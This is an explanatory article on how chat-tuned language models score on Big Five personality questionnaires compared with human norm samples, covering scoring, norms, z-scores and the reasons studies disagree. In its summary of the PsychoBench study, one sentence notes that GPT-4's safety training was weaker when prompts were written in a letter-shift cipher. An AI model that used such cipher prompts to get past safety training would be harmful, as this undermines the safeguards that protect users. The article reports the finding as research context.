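# The high-agreeableness, low-neuroticism profile of chat-tuned language models compared with human norms

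## How is a Big Five score compared with a human norm?

Chat-tuned language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to act as helpful assistants. Since about 2022, researchers have given language models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Chat-tuned models' answers usually describe someone agreeable, conscientious, open and calm, and they vary less than the answers of a human sample. Judging how far this profile differs from the human one requires knowing how psychologists turn answers into a score and how they decide that a score is high.

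### The five traits and the scoring of items

The Big Five are five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. Psychologists identified them through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. The descriptions below follow *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2022), an early attempt to give a Big Five questionnaire to language models. The sample items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free online collection of more than 3,000 questionnaire statements.

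| Trait | A person with a high score is | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, creative, willing to try new things | "Have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | organised, self-disciplined, focused on goals | "Am always prepared" |
| Extraversion | outgoing, energetic, assertive | "Am the life of the party" |
| Agreeableness | compassionate, kind, tolerant | "Sympathize with others' feelings" |
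| Neuroticism | anxious, self-conscious, quick to feel negative emotions | "Get stressed out easily" |

Many questionnaires replace neuroticism with emotional stability, which is the same trait with the scoring turned round.

Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). Agreeing with a forward-keyed statement raises the trait score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed one, such as "Insult people" for agreeableness, lowers it. Under the scoring rule in *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores*, a forward-keyed answer counts as given, a reverse-keyed answer counts as 6 minus the answer, and the trait score is the sum. The 50-item questionnaire on the IPIP's page *New IPIP 50 item scale* has six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items for agreeableness. Someone who answers 4 to all six forward-keyed items and 2 to all four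 reverse-keyed items scores 24 + 16 = 40, an average of 4.0 per item.

The share of reverse-scored items varies considerably by trait. On the same questionnaire, eight of the ten emotional stability items describe distress and are reverse-scored. A person who answered 4 to all fifty statements without reading them would score 3.2 on agreeableness but only 2.4 on emotional stability, and so would appear rather nervous.

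Papers also report scores on different scales, which makes them harder to compare. Some give the average per item (1 to 5), some give the sum of ten items (10 to 50), and Caron and Srivastava use a range of 0 to 40. Dividing a 0 to 40 score by 10 and adding 1 converts it to the 1 to 5 scale. Neuroticism on the 1 to 5 scale is 6 minus emotional stability.

### The questionnaires

Most studies of models use at least one of five inventories. The IPIP-50 is the questionnaire just described, with ten items per trait. The IPIP-100 measures the same five traits with twenty items each. The BFI-44, or Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements rated on a five-point scale. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) quotes one of its agreeableness items, "Is helpful and unselfish with others". The BFI-2, a later revision, adds narrower facets beneath the broad traits (*FATE-5*, 2026). The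 IPIP-NEO-300 is the longest, with 60 items per trait spread over six facets, such as trust and modesty within agreeableness.

Shortening a questionnaire can also change the balance of its keying. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, Johnson (2014) cut the IPIP-NEO-300 to 120 items, which raised the share of forward-keyed neuroticism items from 55 to 71 percent and lowered the share of forward-keyed agreeableness items from 40 to 29 percent. Johnson knowingly accepted this because he had seen little convincing evidence that a habit of agreeing or disagreeing plays an important part in personality measurement. His judgement was about people, and it would need to be tested before being applied to language models.

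### Norm samples

A score of 4.0 means little unless we know how other people score. Researchers therefore compare it with a norm sample, a large group of respondents whose answers give a mean and a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean.

For the IPIP-NEO-300, researchers often use a publicly archived file of 20,993 respondents from Kajonius and Johnson's (2019) *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"*. The respondents filled in the questionnaire on Johnson's website between September 1999 and March 2000. They found the site themselves or heard of it from others, without being recruited. In his 2014 article, Johnson counted 21,588 people after removing duplicates, careless answers and questionnaires with too many gaps, which is more than the archived file holds. Their average age was 26.2, and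 about 64 percent were women.

The usual norm for the IPIP-50 is OpenPsychometrics' *IPIP-FFM Dataset* (2018), which contains answers from over a million people who took an interactive personality test online between 2016 and 2018. The same site offers an older file of 19,719 cases. In *Information about Norms and Data Sets*, the IPIP advises researchers to avoid the older file, partly because its documentation leaves unclear whether the fourth trait is scored towards neuroticism or towards emotional stability. Getting the direction wrong would reverse a finding that models are unusually calm.

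Norms for the Big Five Inventory can come from *The Big Five Across Socioeconomic Status* (Hughes, Costello and colleagues, 2021), which uses answers from a large online project described in *The Attitudes, Identities, and Individual Differences (AIID) Study and Dataset* (Hughes, Nosek and colleagues). Hughes, Costello and colleagues tested whether the questionnaire works the same way for people with different education, income and occupations. The questionnaire mostly did, and personality was nearly independent of social position, with most correlations below 0.1. This is mildly reassuring about web samples in general, because having too many graduates in a sample need not change its average personality scores much.

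None of these samples was drawn at random from a population, though. Their members had internet access and chose to take part, and many wanted to read about themselves at the end. The British Psychological Society summarised research by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which people who volunteered for a further study scored lower on neuroticism than the 29 who declined. If that holds widely, norms from volunteers describe a calmer group than the public, and comparing a model with them will understate how calm it is relative to the public. But 29 is a small number, and people who seek out a personality test may differ from people who agree to a researcher's request. The average for emotional stability in the Open Psychometrics sample is 2.93, just under the midpoint of the scale, which does not suggest an especially calm group. Buchanan's *Personality biases in different types of 'internet samples'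 can influence research outcomes* also points to small personality differences between online participants who came by different routes.

Norms also depend on age and sex. Women tend to score higher than men on agreeableness, so a mostly female sample will tend to have a slightly higher average for that trait. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) has separate tables for people aged 14 to 17, 18 to 25, and 30 or over. A language model fits none of these tables, and the standard IPIP-50 instruction to compare oneself with people of the same sex and roughly the same age has no clear meaning for a model.

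The IPIP cautions against ready-made norms even for people, because it is seldom obvious that the person or group being studied belongs to the population the norms came from. It recommends local norms instead, so a teacher would compare students with the rest of their class. Researchers asking how a model differs from humans have no such local group. They have to choose a human sample, say which one it is, and interpret the result as a position relative to that sample.

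### From a score to a percentile

The comparison itself takes one line of arithmetic:

z = (score − human mean) / human SD

The z-score is the number of standard deviations (SDs) between a score and the human mean, where the SD measures the spread between people. The spread between a model's own repeated answers is usually much smaller, so using it instead would give much larger values that don't show how unusual the score would be in a person.

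For example, if a model scores 4.4 on agreeableness and the human sample has a mean of 3.7 and an SD of 0.64, the model's z-score is (4.4 − 3.7) / 0.64 = 1.09. If human scores are normally distributed, this puts the model at about the 86th percentile. The IPIP's *Interpreting Individual IPIP Scale Scores* gives a rule of thumb that scores within half an SD of the mean are "average". That range covers about 38 percent of people in a normal distribution, and the model's score is well above it. A calm respondent gets a negative z-score on neuroticism and a positive z-score of the same size on emotional stability.

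A model's z-score and percentile depend on the human norm as well as on the model's own score. Caron and Srivastava list the mean and SD of the Open Psychometrics sample, which for agreeableness come to 3.77 and 0.73 on the 1 to 5 scale. Against that norm, the same score of 4.4 gives z = 0.86, or about the 80th percentile.

Percentiles for agreeableness are also approximate because the scores do not follow a bell curve. Most people describe themselves as fairly kind, and a smaller number trail off towards the low end. In the Open Psychometrics sample, the mean is 3.77 and the median, the score that splits the group in half, is 3.90. The normal formula places a score of 3.90 at the 57th percentile, although it is actually at about the 50th. The problem is worse at the top of the scale, where a perfect 5.0 is only 1.68 SDs above the mean. A normal curve with this mean and SD would put nearly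 5 percent of people above the highest possible score.

Researchers with the raw data can avoid the formula by counting how many people scored lower. Caron and Srivastava report their results as percentiles of the human distribution. GPT-2, an early language model, scored 24 out of 40 on agreeableness, which they place at the 25th percentile. The normal formula would place it at about the 30th.

The same ceiling limits z-scores. Against this norm, no person or model can score 2 SDs above the mean on agreeableness, but the highest possible score on emotional stability is 2.4 SDs above the mean. A larger z-score on emotional stability than on agreeableness may therefore reflect the higher ceiling for emotional stability.

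### Giving the questionnaire to a model

Researchers test a model through a prompt, the text they send to it, and the details of the prompt vary a lot between studies. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) used a plain prompt with one statement and an instruction to reply with a single number, where 1 stands for strong disagreement. When the researchers added a line telling the model to answer as if it were a person, its answers changed. According to the IPIP, the order of items and the number of answer options don't matter much when people respond, but nobody can assume the same for models.

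Researchers can present the items one at a time or together. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 chat-tuned models each of the 300 IPIP-NEO items in a fresh context, without the model's earlier answers. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, put each questionnaire, including the BFI-2, into a single prompt. This is closer to what a human respondent sees, but it lets a model match later answers to earlier ones.

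Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model picks its most probable answer nearly every time, and at higher values its answers vary. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) used a temperature of zero. Fedorinina and colleagues tried 0, 0.1, 1 and each model's default, with three runs at each setting. Researchers usually average such runs to get the model's score, but ten runs of one model still count as one respondent rather than ten.

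Models also decline to answer, or give answers that don't fit the scale. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the IPIP-50 and six other questionnaires to nine recent models, in English and Chinese, with a fixed item order and five independent runs per language. After a set retry procedure, nearly 18 percent of the IPIP-50 answers were still missing, including 27 percent of those for emotional stability. An emotional stability score may therefore be based on only about three quarters of the answers it should have, and there is no reason to think the missing ones are random. Fedorinina and colleagues dealt with the problem before their main experiment by choosing the prompt that produced the fewest refusals.

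A prompt can also assign the model a character. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer the IPIP-50 as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, and obtained scores across the human range. Such scores describe the character, whereas a model's default profile comes from prompts that don't assign one.

Finally, the kind of model being tested matters. A base model has only been pretrained, so it continues text and does not reliably follow an instruction to reply with a number. Caron and Srivastava tested two models without chat tuning. They turned each item into a sentence with a gap ("I am ... the life of the party") and recorded which of five adverbs, from "never" to "always", the model assigned the highest probability. A chat-tuned model has been trained further as an assistant and can take the questionnaire more or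 less as a person would. Papers also call such models instruction-tuned or aligned.

### Response biases

Answers to a personality questionnaire depend on more than the trait being measured. They can also reflect response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of what an item says.

Acquiescence is a response bias in which a respondent tends to agree with items whatever their content. Meyer and colleagues illustrate it with a respondent who agrees with both "I worry about things", a forward-keyed neuroticism item, and "I keep my cool", a reverse-keyed one.

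Socially desirable responding means giving the answers that make the respondent look good instead of the accurate ones. Reverse keying doesn't protect against it, because a person who wants to seem kind will agree with "Take time out for others" and disagree with "Insult people".

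## Where do chat-tuned models score against human samples?

In April 2026, Shao and colleagues gave the IPIP-50 to nine chat-tuned models from six developers and compared the scores with those of 603,322 people. The human answers came from the OpenPsychometrics dataset. The researchers kept only people whose IP address appeared once and who gave valid answers to all 50 items. They averaged each model's Chinese and English scores before calculating its z-scores.

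On this questionnaire, the models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness, and their scores varied less. Models and people overlapped most on extraversion. The largest standardised gaps were in conscientiousness and emotional stability, so the models differed from the average person more in describing themselves as organised and calm than in describing themselves as kind. This may be partly because the maximum possible z-score is lower for agreeableness.

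Openness was among the models' highest scores, but its gap from the human mean was not among the largest, because people also rate themselves as imaginative and curious.

Each model was prompted to answer as the AI model it was, based on its usual tendencies, and to reply "N/A" where an item had no stable counterpart in an AI. The scores therefore cover only the items the models answered. Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 clearly diverged on conscientiousness and emotional stability, while two versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 gave nearly the same answers throughout. The models tended to score lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness in Chinese than in English, and higher on extraversion. Shao and colleagues averaged the two languages and used one human reference for both, so their z-scores don't show this difference.

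Results from six other questionnaires were consistent with this profile. Most models scored high on concern for fairness and strangers' welfare, and low on social dominance, excuses for immoral conduct and enjoyment of cruelty. The researchers did not compare these scores with a human sample, so the scores show only that the models describe themselves consistently across questionnaires.

### Earlier comparisons

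The first comparisons, in 2022, found models fairly close to people. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) summarises two of them. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and two instruction-tuned models. Every Big Five score fell within one SD of the human mean except one model's openness. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg used the HEXACO, a six-trait questionnaire that adds honesty-humility to the Big Five and measures emotionality in place of neuroticism. GPT-3 scored somewhat above people on honesty-humility and somewhat below them on emotionality, and its profile changed with the temperature setting.

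In 2023, Jiang and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models answered like a highly conscientious and agreeable person, according to the review of earlier work in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). According to the same review, such research has shown that scores are stable and differ between models, but not that a score means the same thing in a model as in a person.

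Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who is ChatGPT?*, introduced PsychoBench, a set of thirteen questionnaires with human scores collected from published studies. They ran each questionnaire ten times on each of five models, with the items shuffled. The prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that could reply only with numbers. They also tested GPT-4 with prompts written in a simple cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. Earlier work had found that GPT-4's safety training was less effective when it conversed in cipher.

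Bodroža and colleagues tested GPT-3 twice in December 2022, five days apart. After a reviewer asked for more models, they tested six others twice in June 2024, also five days apart. They used the BFI-2 and the HEXACO and told the models to pretend to be human. When a model did not readily comply, they asked it to pretend "just for the sake of the game".

These two studies report means and SDs for both models and people but not z-scores, so the z-scores in the table are calculated from those figures. Each cell gives the mean, the SD in brackets, and then the z-score.

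| Inventory | Respondent | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Openness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | People in Huang and colleagues (1,221) | 3.6 (0.7) | 3.3 (0.8) | 3.5 (0.7) | 3.9 (0.7) | 3.2 (0.9) |
| BFI-44 | Llama 2 7B | 3.8 (0.4), +0.29 | 2.7 (0.4), −0.75 | 3.9 (0.3), +0.57 | 4.2 (0.3), +0.43 | 3.6 (0.2), +0.44 |
| BFI-44 | Llama 2 13B | 4.7 (0.3), +1.57 | 1.9 (0.5), −1.75 | 4.4 (0.3), +1.29 | 4.1 (0.4), +0.29 | 3.9 (0.4), +0.78 |
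| BFI-44 | text-davinci-003 | 4.9 (0.1), +1.86 | 1.5 (0.1), −2.25 | 4.6 (0.1), +1.57 | 4.8 (0.2), +1.29 | 4.0 (0.4), +0.89 |
| BFI-44 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.4 (0.2), +1.14 | 2.3 (0.4), −1.25 | 4.3 (0.3), +1.14 | 4.2 (0.3), +0.43 | 3.7 (0.2), +0.56 |
| BFI-44 | GPT-4 | 4.8 (0.4), +1.71 | 1.6 (0.6), −2.13 | 4.7 (0.4), +1.71 | 4.2 (0.6), +0.43 | 3.5 (0.5), +0.33 |
| BFI-44 | GPT-4, prompts in cipher | 3.9 (0.7), +0.43 | 2.2 (0.6), −1.38 | 3.9 (0.6), +0.57 | 3.8 (0.6), −0.14 | 3.6 (0.4), +0.44 |
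| BFI-2 | People in Bodroža and colleagues (internet sample) | 3.68 (0.64) | 3.07 (0.87) | 3.43 (0.77) | 3.92 (0.65) | 3.23 (0.80) |
| BFI-2 | GPT-3 | 4.29 (0.06), +0.95 | 2.58 (0.35), −0.56 | 3.59 (0.12), +0.21 | 4.13 (0.29), +0.32 | 3.46 (0.18), +0.29 |
| BFI-2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.67 (0.00), −0.02 | 2.96 (0.18), −0.13 | 3.75 (0.24), +0.42 | 3.96 (0.06), +0.06 | 3.63 (0.06), +0.50 |
| BFI-2 | GPT-4 | 3.58 (0.35), −0.16 | 2.33 (0.00), −0.85 | 3.67 (0.00), +0.31 | 3.71 (0.06), −0.32 | 3.25 (0.11), +0.03 |
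| BFI-2 | GPT-4o | 4.30 (0.18), +0.97 | 3.04 (0.41), −0.03 | 4.21 (0.06), +1.01 | 4.17 (0.12), +0.38 | 3.67 (0.00), +0.55 |
| BFI-2 | Gemini | 4.17 (0.23), +0.77 | 2.71 (0.30), −0.41 | 3.96 (0.53), +0.69 | 3.42 (0.35), −0.77 | 2.75 (0.24), −0.60 |
| BFI-2 | Llama 3 | 4.33 (0.00), +1.02 | 2.50 (0.00), −0.66 | 3.75 (0.11), +0.42 | 4.00 (0.35), +0.12 | 3.59 (0.12), +0.45 |
| BFI-2 | Mixtral | 4.25 (0.00), +0.89 | 2.67 (0.35), −0.46 | 4.13 (0.18), +0.91 | 4.04 (0.06), +0.18 | 3.17 (0.12), −0.08 |

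The models' SDs measure variation across repeated runs of the test (ten for the BFI-44, two for the BFI-2), not across different respondents. Huang and colleagues round their figures to one decimal place, so their models' z-scores could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2. The nine models from Shao and colleagues are absent because the paper presents their scores in graphs.

### Agreeableness

The table has twelve agreeableness results besides the cipher test, and ten of them are above the human mean, though by widely varying amounts. On the BFI-44, four of the five models are more than one SD above the human mean, and text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model from before ChatGPT, scores within a tenth of a point of the maximum. On the BFI-2, only Llama 3 is more than one SD above the human mean, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 score almost exactly at it.

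Bodroža and colleagues treat any score within one SD of the human mean as average, so they conclude that most of the models' scores are in the human range. Under this lenient rule, GPT-4o's BFI-2 agreeableness score of 4.30 counts as average, although about 83 percent of people would score lower if human scores were normally distributed. Llama 3's 4.33 counts as above average. Huang and colleagues instead used significance tests to compare a model's ten runs with the human sample, in effect treating the runs as ten respondents. Because the runs differ so little, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Much of the two papers' apparent disagreement about how human-like the models are comes from these rules, which the z-scores avoid.

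The same seven models look far more agreeable on the HEXACO than on the BFI-2. The human mean on the HEXACO is 2.78 (SD 0.63), and six of the seven models exceed it by more than one SD. GPT-4, slightly below average on the BFI-2, scores 4.07, or 2.0 SDs above the mean. HEXACO agreeableness mainly measures patience and forgiveness, and a low score reflects anger, which Big Five questionnaires usually count towards neuroticism. The lower human mean also leaves more room to score above it, since a perfect 5.0 would be 3.5 SDs above the mean on the HEXACO but only 2.1 on the BFI-2.

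Some models that score high on agreeableness also score high on traits that psychologists regard as roughly opposed to it. PsychoBench includes a 12-item questionnaire for three of these traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical attitude to others) and psychopathy. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about one SD above the human mean on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but also 1.14 SDs above it on agreeableness. Llama 2 13B had one of the highest agreeableness scores and a psychopathy score 0.9 SDs above the human mean. GPT-4 scored below the human mean on all three traits. Bodroža and colleagues found that Mixtral was 0.89 SDs above people on agreeableness and 1.3 above them on Machiavellianism. High scores on both are unusual in a person, and they suggest that these models did not describe themselves consistently from one questionnaire to the next.

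By contrast, most of the 22 models in the newer Russian-language study by Fedorinina and colleagues had raised scores for hostility, especially suspicion and indirect hostility. In a smaller part of the study, 15 people aged 22 to 33 filled in the questionnaires and then asked the chatbots they normally used to do the same. The chatbots scored higher than their users on several aggression and hostility scales. These 15 people are not a norm sample, and the chatbots' memory functions may have carried over something about the user. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons with people for models released in 2026, and its results do not show uniformly agreeable models.

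### Neuroticism

All twelve neuroticism results in the table are below the human mean, so the direction is more consistent than for agreeableness. On the BFI-44, four models score between 1.25 and 2.25 SDs below the human mean. On the BFI-2, the largest gap is 0.85 SDs, and GPT-4o's score of 3.04 is nearly the same as the human mean of 3.07.

On the BFI-44, the average gap is also wider for neuroticism (1.6 SDs) than for agreeableness (1.3 SDs), much as in the 2026 results. This is because the average person in that sample is 2.3 points from the bottom of the scale for neuroticism but only 1.4 points from the top for agreeableness. As a share of the available distance, the five models are more extreme on agreeableness, where they cover about 66 percent, than on neuroticism, where they cover 57 percent.

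PsychoBench also provides the strongest evidence against simply saying that models are calm. Huang and colleagues gave the same models the revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which measures neuroticism with 24 yes-or-no questions. Men in the human sample averaged 10.5 (SD 5.8) and women 12.5 (SD 5.1). GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.8, almost the maximum. That is 1.9 SDs above the men and 1.8 above the women, though the same model scored 1.25 SDs below people on the BFI-44. Text-davinci-003 went from 2.25 SDs below the human mean on the BFI-44 to 1.0 above the male mean and 0.8 above the female mean on the Eysenck questionnaire. GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B scored low on both. A model that tends to answer yes would score high because the questions ask about worries and bad moods, but we can't tell from the published averages whether that happened here.

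Fedorinina and colleagues report a similar result for newer models. On an older Eysenck questionnaire in Russian, almost all of their 22 models scored high on neuroticism, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna the lowest. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 100 and did not use published norms, so "high" means high on that range, not high compared with the average person. When they compared chatbots with the 15 users, the chatbots scored lower on anxiety and depression. The result therefore depends on the questionnaire and the standard of comparison.

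Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, found that GPT-3.5 scored slightly above the human mean for neuroticism. She gave it the Big Five Inventory on four dates between 1 June and 10 July 2023, after asking it to pretend that it was not an AI. It scored 3.25 for neuroticism each time, and its other four traits were within the normal range for men, the norm she used. GPT-4, Grok and a version of GPT-3.5 without safety training also scored 3.25, as did GPT-3.5 when she asked it to adopt a persona with negative traits. Yet their answers to the individual items differed and used the whole scale from 1 to 5. Speed leaves the cause open but suggests it could be chance. A scoring mistake seems at least as likely, since a persona with negative traits and an ordinary assistant should not get identical scores from different answers. Until someone rescores the answers, the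 figure is weak evidence that models are as anxious as people.

### Conscientiousness, openness and extraversion

Models score above the human mean on conscientiousness in all twelve results, which fits the 2026 finding that it is one of the two traits on which models differ most from people. The average gap is 1.3 SDs on the BFI-44, nearly the same as for agreeableness, and 0.6 SDs on the BFI-2, where only GPT-4o is more than one SD above the mean. This is unsurprising, because developers train assistants to be thorough and reliable, and the models describe themselves that way. Conscientiousness is one of the most consistent parts of the profile, so describing the profile as just friendly and calm is incomplete.

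The evidence for high openness is weaker. Text-davinci-003 is the only model in the table that scores more than one SD above the human mean, and on the BFI-2 the seven models average 3.92, the same as the human mean. Models score high on openness in absolute terms, but so do people who take personality tests online.

Of the five traits, the models score closest to humans on extraversion. All twelve models in the table are less than one SD from the human mean, and ten are above it. Huang and colleagues attribute the slightly raised scores to the models' role as conversational chatbots, but Gemini, also a chatbot, scores 0.60 SDs below the human mean.

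### Why the studies disagree

The choice of questionnaire has the clearest effect on scores, because several studies changed it while keeping the model the same. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave five models five questionnaires: the BFI-44, a HEXACO questionnaire, the 20-item Mini-IPIP, a 60-item version of the IPIP-NEO and the Ten-Item Personality Inventory. They had GPT-4o reword the items so the models could not simply repeat answers from their training data. They presented the items in random order, in groups of ten, and ran each questionnaire 100 times.

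The usual profile recurs only in part across these questionnaires. Averaged over the five models, agreeableness was 4.4 on the IPIP-NEO, 4.3 on the Mini-IPIP and 3.9 on the BFI, all scored from 1 to 5, and 5.8 on the ten-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. It was only 3.3 on the HEXACO. Neuroticism was low on the IPIP-NEO (2.1), the Mini-IPIP (2.2) and the ten-item questionnaire (2.4 out of 7), but every model scored between 3.0 and 3.4 on the BFI and between 3.1 and 3.7 on the HEXACO. Conscientiousness averaged 4.3 on the BFI and 3.2 on the Mini-IPIP.

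Bhandari and colleagues conclude that neuroticism is lower than the other traits across all the tests, but in their HEXACO results it was the highest of the five scores for three of the models. The paper has no human sample, and a trait's rank within a model doesn't show how the model compares with people, who also tend to score lower on neuroticism than on agreeableness. Against the BFI norm from PsychoBench, the five models average a z-score of −0.08 for neuroticism and +0.46 for agreeableness, which would put them close to the human average on neuroticism and somewhat above it on agreeableness. This comparison is rough because the norm is for the original wording of the items, and the models were tested on reworded items.

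The rewording may itself have affected the BFI result. The researchers checked each new item with a program that measures how similar two sentences are, but such programs can rate sentences with opposite meanings as very similar. If the rewording reversed an item's meaning, it would pull a very low neuroticism score towards the middle. GPT-4's neuroticism score was 3.3 on this version of the BFI and 1.6 in PsychoBench. But rewording does not always matter. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with five wordings of the BFI items, which the researchers checked by hand, combined with five sets of instructions, ten languages and different answer formats. When they compared each option with all the others on each trait, only 7 of 135 differences were larger than 0.15 points.

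The prompt is the next likely cause, and the identity it gives the model seems to matter. Huang and colleagues addressed the model as a helpful assistant, Shao and colleagues addressed it as an AI model, and both found scores clearly different from people's. Bodroža and colleagues told the models to pretend to be human, Speed told them to pretend not to be an AI, and both found scores much nearer to the human average. A model that imitates a typical person should produce roughly typical scores. GPT-3.5's replies when Speed asked what it was doing also fit this explanation. Some described answering as a human would, and others described a persona built from positive human traits. Such replies are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its answers, but they show that the instruction doesn't specify what kind of human to imitate.

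These studies also used different questionnaires and model versions, so the comparison is only suggestive. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* came closer to a proper test because its two prompts differed only in the line about answering as a person. The researchers added that line because some models otherwise replied with a standard statement that an AI cannot make such assessments. Choosing a prompt to get a complete set of answers may therefore change the profile that researchers are trying to measure.

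Other settings have smaller or less predictable effects. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six models at different temperatures and found that neuroticism and extraversion were the traits that shifted. Two studies that give the same model the same questionnaire may therefore report different neuroticism scores if one uses temperature zero and the other uses a default setting.

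PsychoBench and the study by Bodroža and colleagues disagree mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo answered differently in each, scoring 4.4 for agreeableness in PsychoBench and 3.67 in the other study. The choice of human sample has a smaller effect. The model's agreeableness in PsychoBench is 1.14 SDs above the mean of that study's own human sample, and it would be 1.13 SDs above the mean of the sample that Bodroža and colleagues used. Its neuroticism is 1.25 SDs below the PsychoBench human mean but would be only 0.89 below the other, because the average person in the PsychoBench sample is more neurotic (3.3 against 3.07).

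It is also unclear who the people in the PsychoBench sample were. The paper's text describes pupils at six high schools in China, but a table lists 1,221 people aged 16 to 28 with an average age of 20. Their mean neuroticism is higher than the 3.07 found in both the OpenPsychometrics sample and the BFI-2 internet sample. If they were mainly students, the difference may reflect their age, and the models would seem less neurotic compared with them than with older adults.

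Differences between model generations explain some of the results, but newer models have not moved steadily further from human scores. Within Llama 2, the larger model was much more agreeable and less neurotic than the smaller one. But among the three OpenAI models in PsychoBench, the oldest had the most extreme scores on both traits, and the next one released, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored closest to people. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* retested GPT-3.5 Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, across two versions, and found no significant change in its scores.

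Model updates can change which prompts work. By late July 2023, GPT-3.5 no longer reliably pretended to be human for Speed, and in early August GPT-4 refused outright on the grounds that it should not do so. A researcher who repeats an old study with a newer model may also have to change the prompt, and then cannot tell whether the model or the prompt changed the score.

GPT-4 in particular also gave unstable answers. In the study by Bodroža and colleagues, its average neuroticism score was exactly the same in both sittings, but its answers to individual items agreed less often than chance would predict. Its answers on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness were just as inconsistent. When a respondent gives high and low answers to the same items on different days, the average tends towards the middle of the scale, which can look like an ordinary human score, so the researchers did not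 interpret those averages. GPT-4's BFI-2 scores are among the closest to people in the table, so this instability weakens one of the main pieces of evidence that a chat-tuned model can have an average personality.

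## How unusual would a person with this profile be?

A person could stand out by being extremely agreeable, by being agreeable, calm, organised, curious and outgoing all at once, or by coming close to most people's idea of a good personality. Evidence that someone is unusual in one of these ways does not show that they are unusual in the others. The models' scores on single traits range from rare to ordinary. If human scores followed a normal distribution, about 1 percent of people would score lower on neuroticism than text-davinci-003 did in PsychoBench, but nearly half would score lower than GPT-4o did on the BFI-2.

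A person could get any of these scores. Shao and colleagues concluded that models' answers fall in restricted regions of the human range, and that these regions differ from model to model. How many people also fall in those regions depends heavily on how the five traits correlate.

### Five high scores at once

Each Big Five trait has an end that people generally regard as better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) treat high agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness and low neuroticism as desirable. Replacing neuroticism with its reverse, emotional stability, makes a higher score more desirable on every trait. The average of the five z-scores then measures how desirable a profile is overall.

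Suppose a respondent scores 1.5 SDs above the human mean on all five. On any one trait, about 7 percent of people would score higher. The respondent's average z-score is also 1.5, but an average of 1.5 is much rarer than a single score of 1.5, because people who are high on one trait are often ordinary on another. The spread of the average between people is

SD of the average = √((1 + 4r) / 5)

where r is the mean correlation between the traits. The formula follows from adding up the variances. Each of the five traits contributes 1, each of the ten pairs contributes 2r, and dividing a sum by five divides its variance by 25, which gives (5 + 20r) / 25. Only the mean correlation matters, so the formula also works when some pairs correlate more strongly than others.

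If the traits were uncorrelated, the SD of the average would be 0.447. The respondent would be 1.5 / 0.447 = 3.35 SDs above the mean, and about 1 person in 2,500 would score higher. With a mean correlation of 0.25, the SD rises to 0.632 and the distance falls to 2.37 SDs, so about 1 person in 113 would score higher. Assuming the traits are uncorrelated makes the profile look more than twenty times as rare.

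In real people, the Big Five traits correlate with one another. Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker combined correlations from 212 samples, with 144,117 people, in *The General Factor of Personality* to test whether a single general factor lies behind the Big Five. Okada and colleagues used the correlations from this meta-analysis to create imaginary respondents with realistic combinations of traits. In human questionnaire data, the mean correlation between traits is usually about 0.2 to 0.3, nearer 0.2 as measured and nearer 0.3 after correction for measurement error. The uncorrected figure suits this calculation better because the z-scores also come from uncorrected scores.

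| Mean correlation between traits | SD of the average | Distance of the respondent from the mean | People who would score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.447 | 3.35 SDs | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.529 | 2.83 SDs | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 2.50 SDs | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.632 | 2.37 SDs | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.663 | 2.26 SDs | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.721 | 2.08 SDs | 1.9% |

Within the realistic range, roughly 1 person in 80 to 1 in 160 would have this profile. That is unusual, but a large company or school would probably have several such people.

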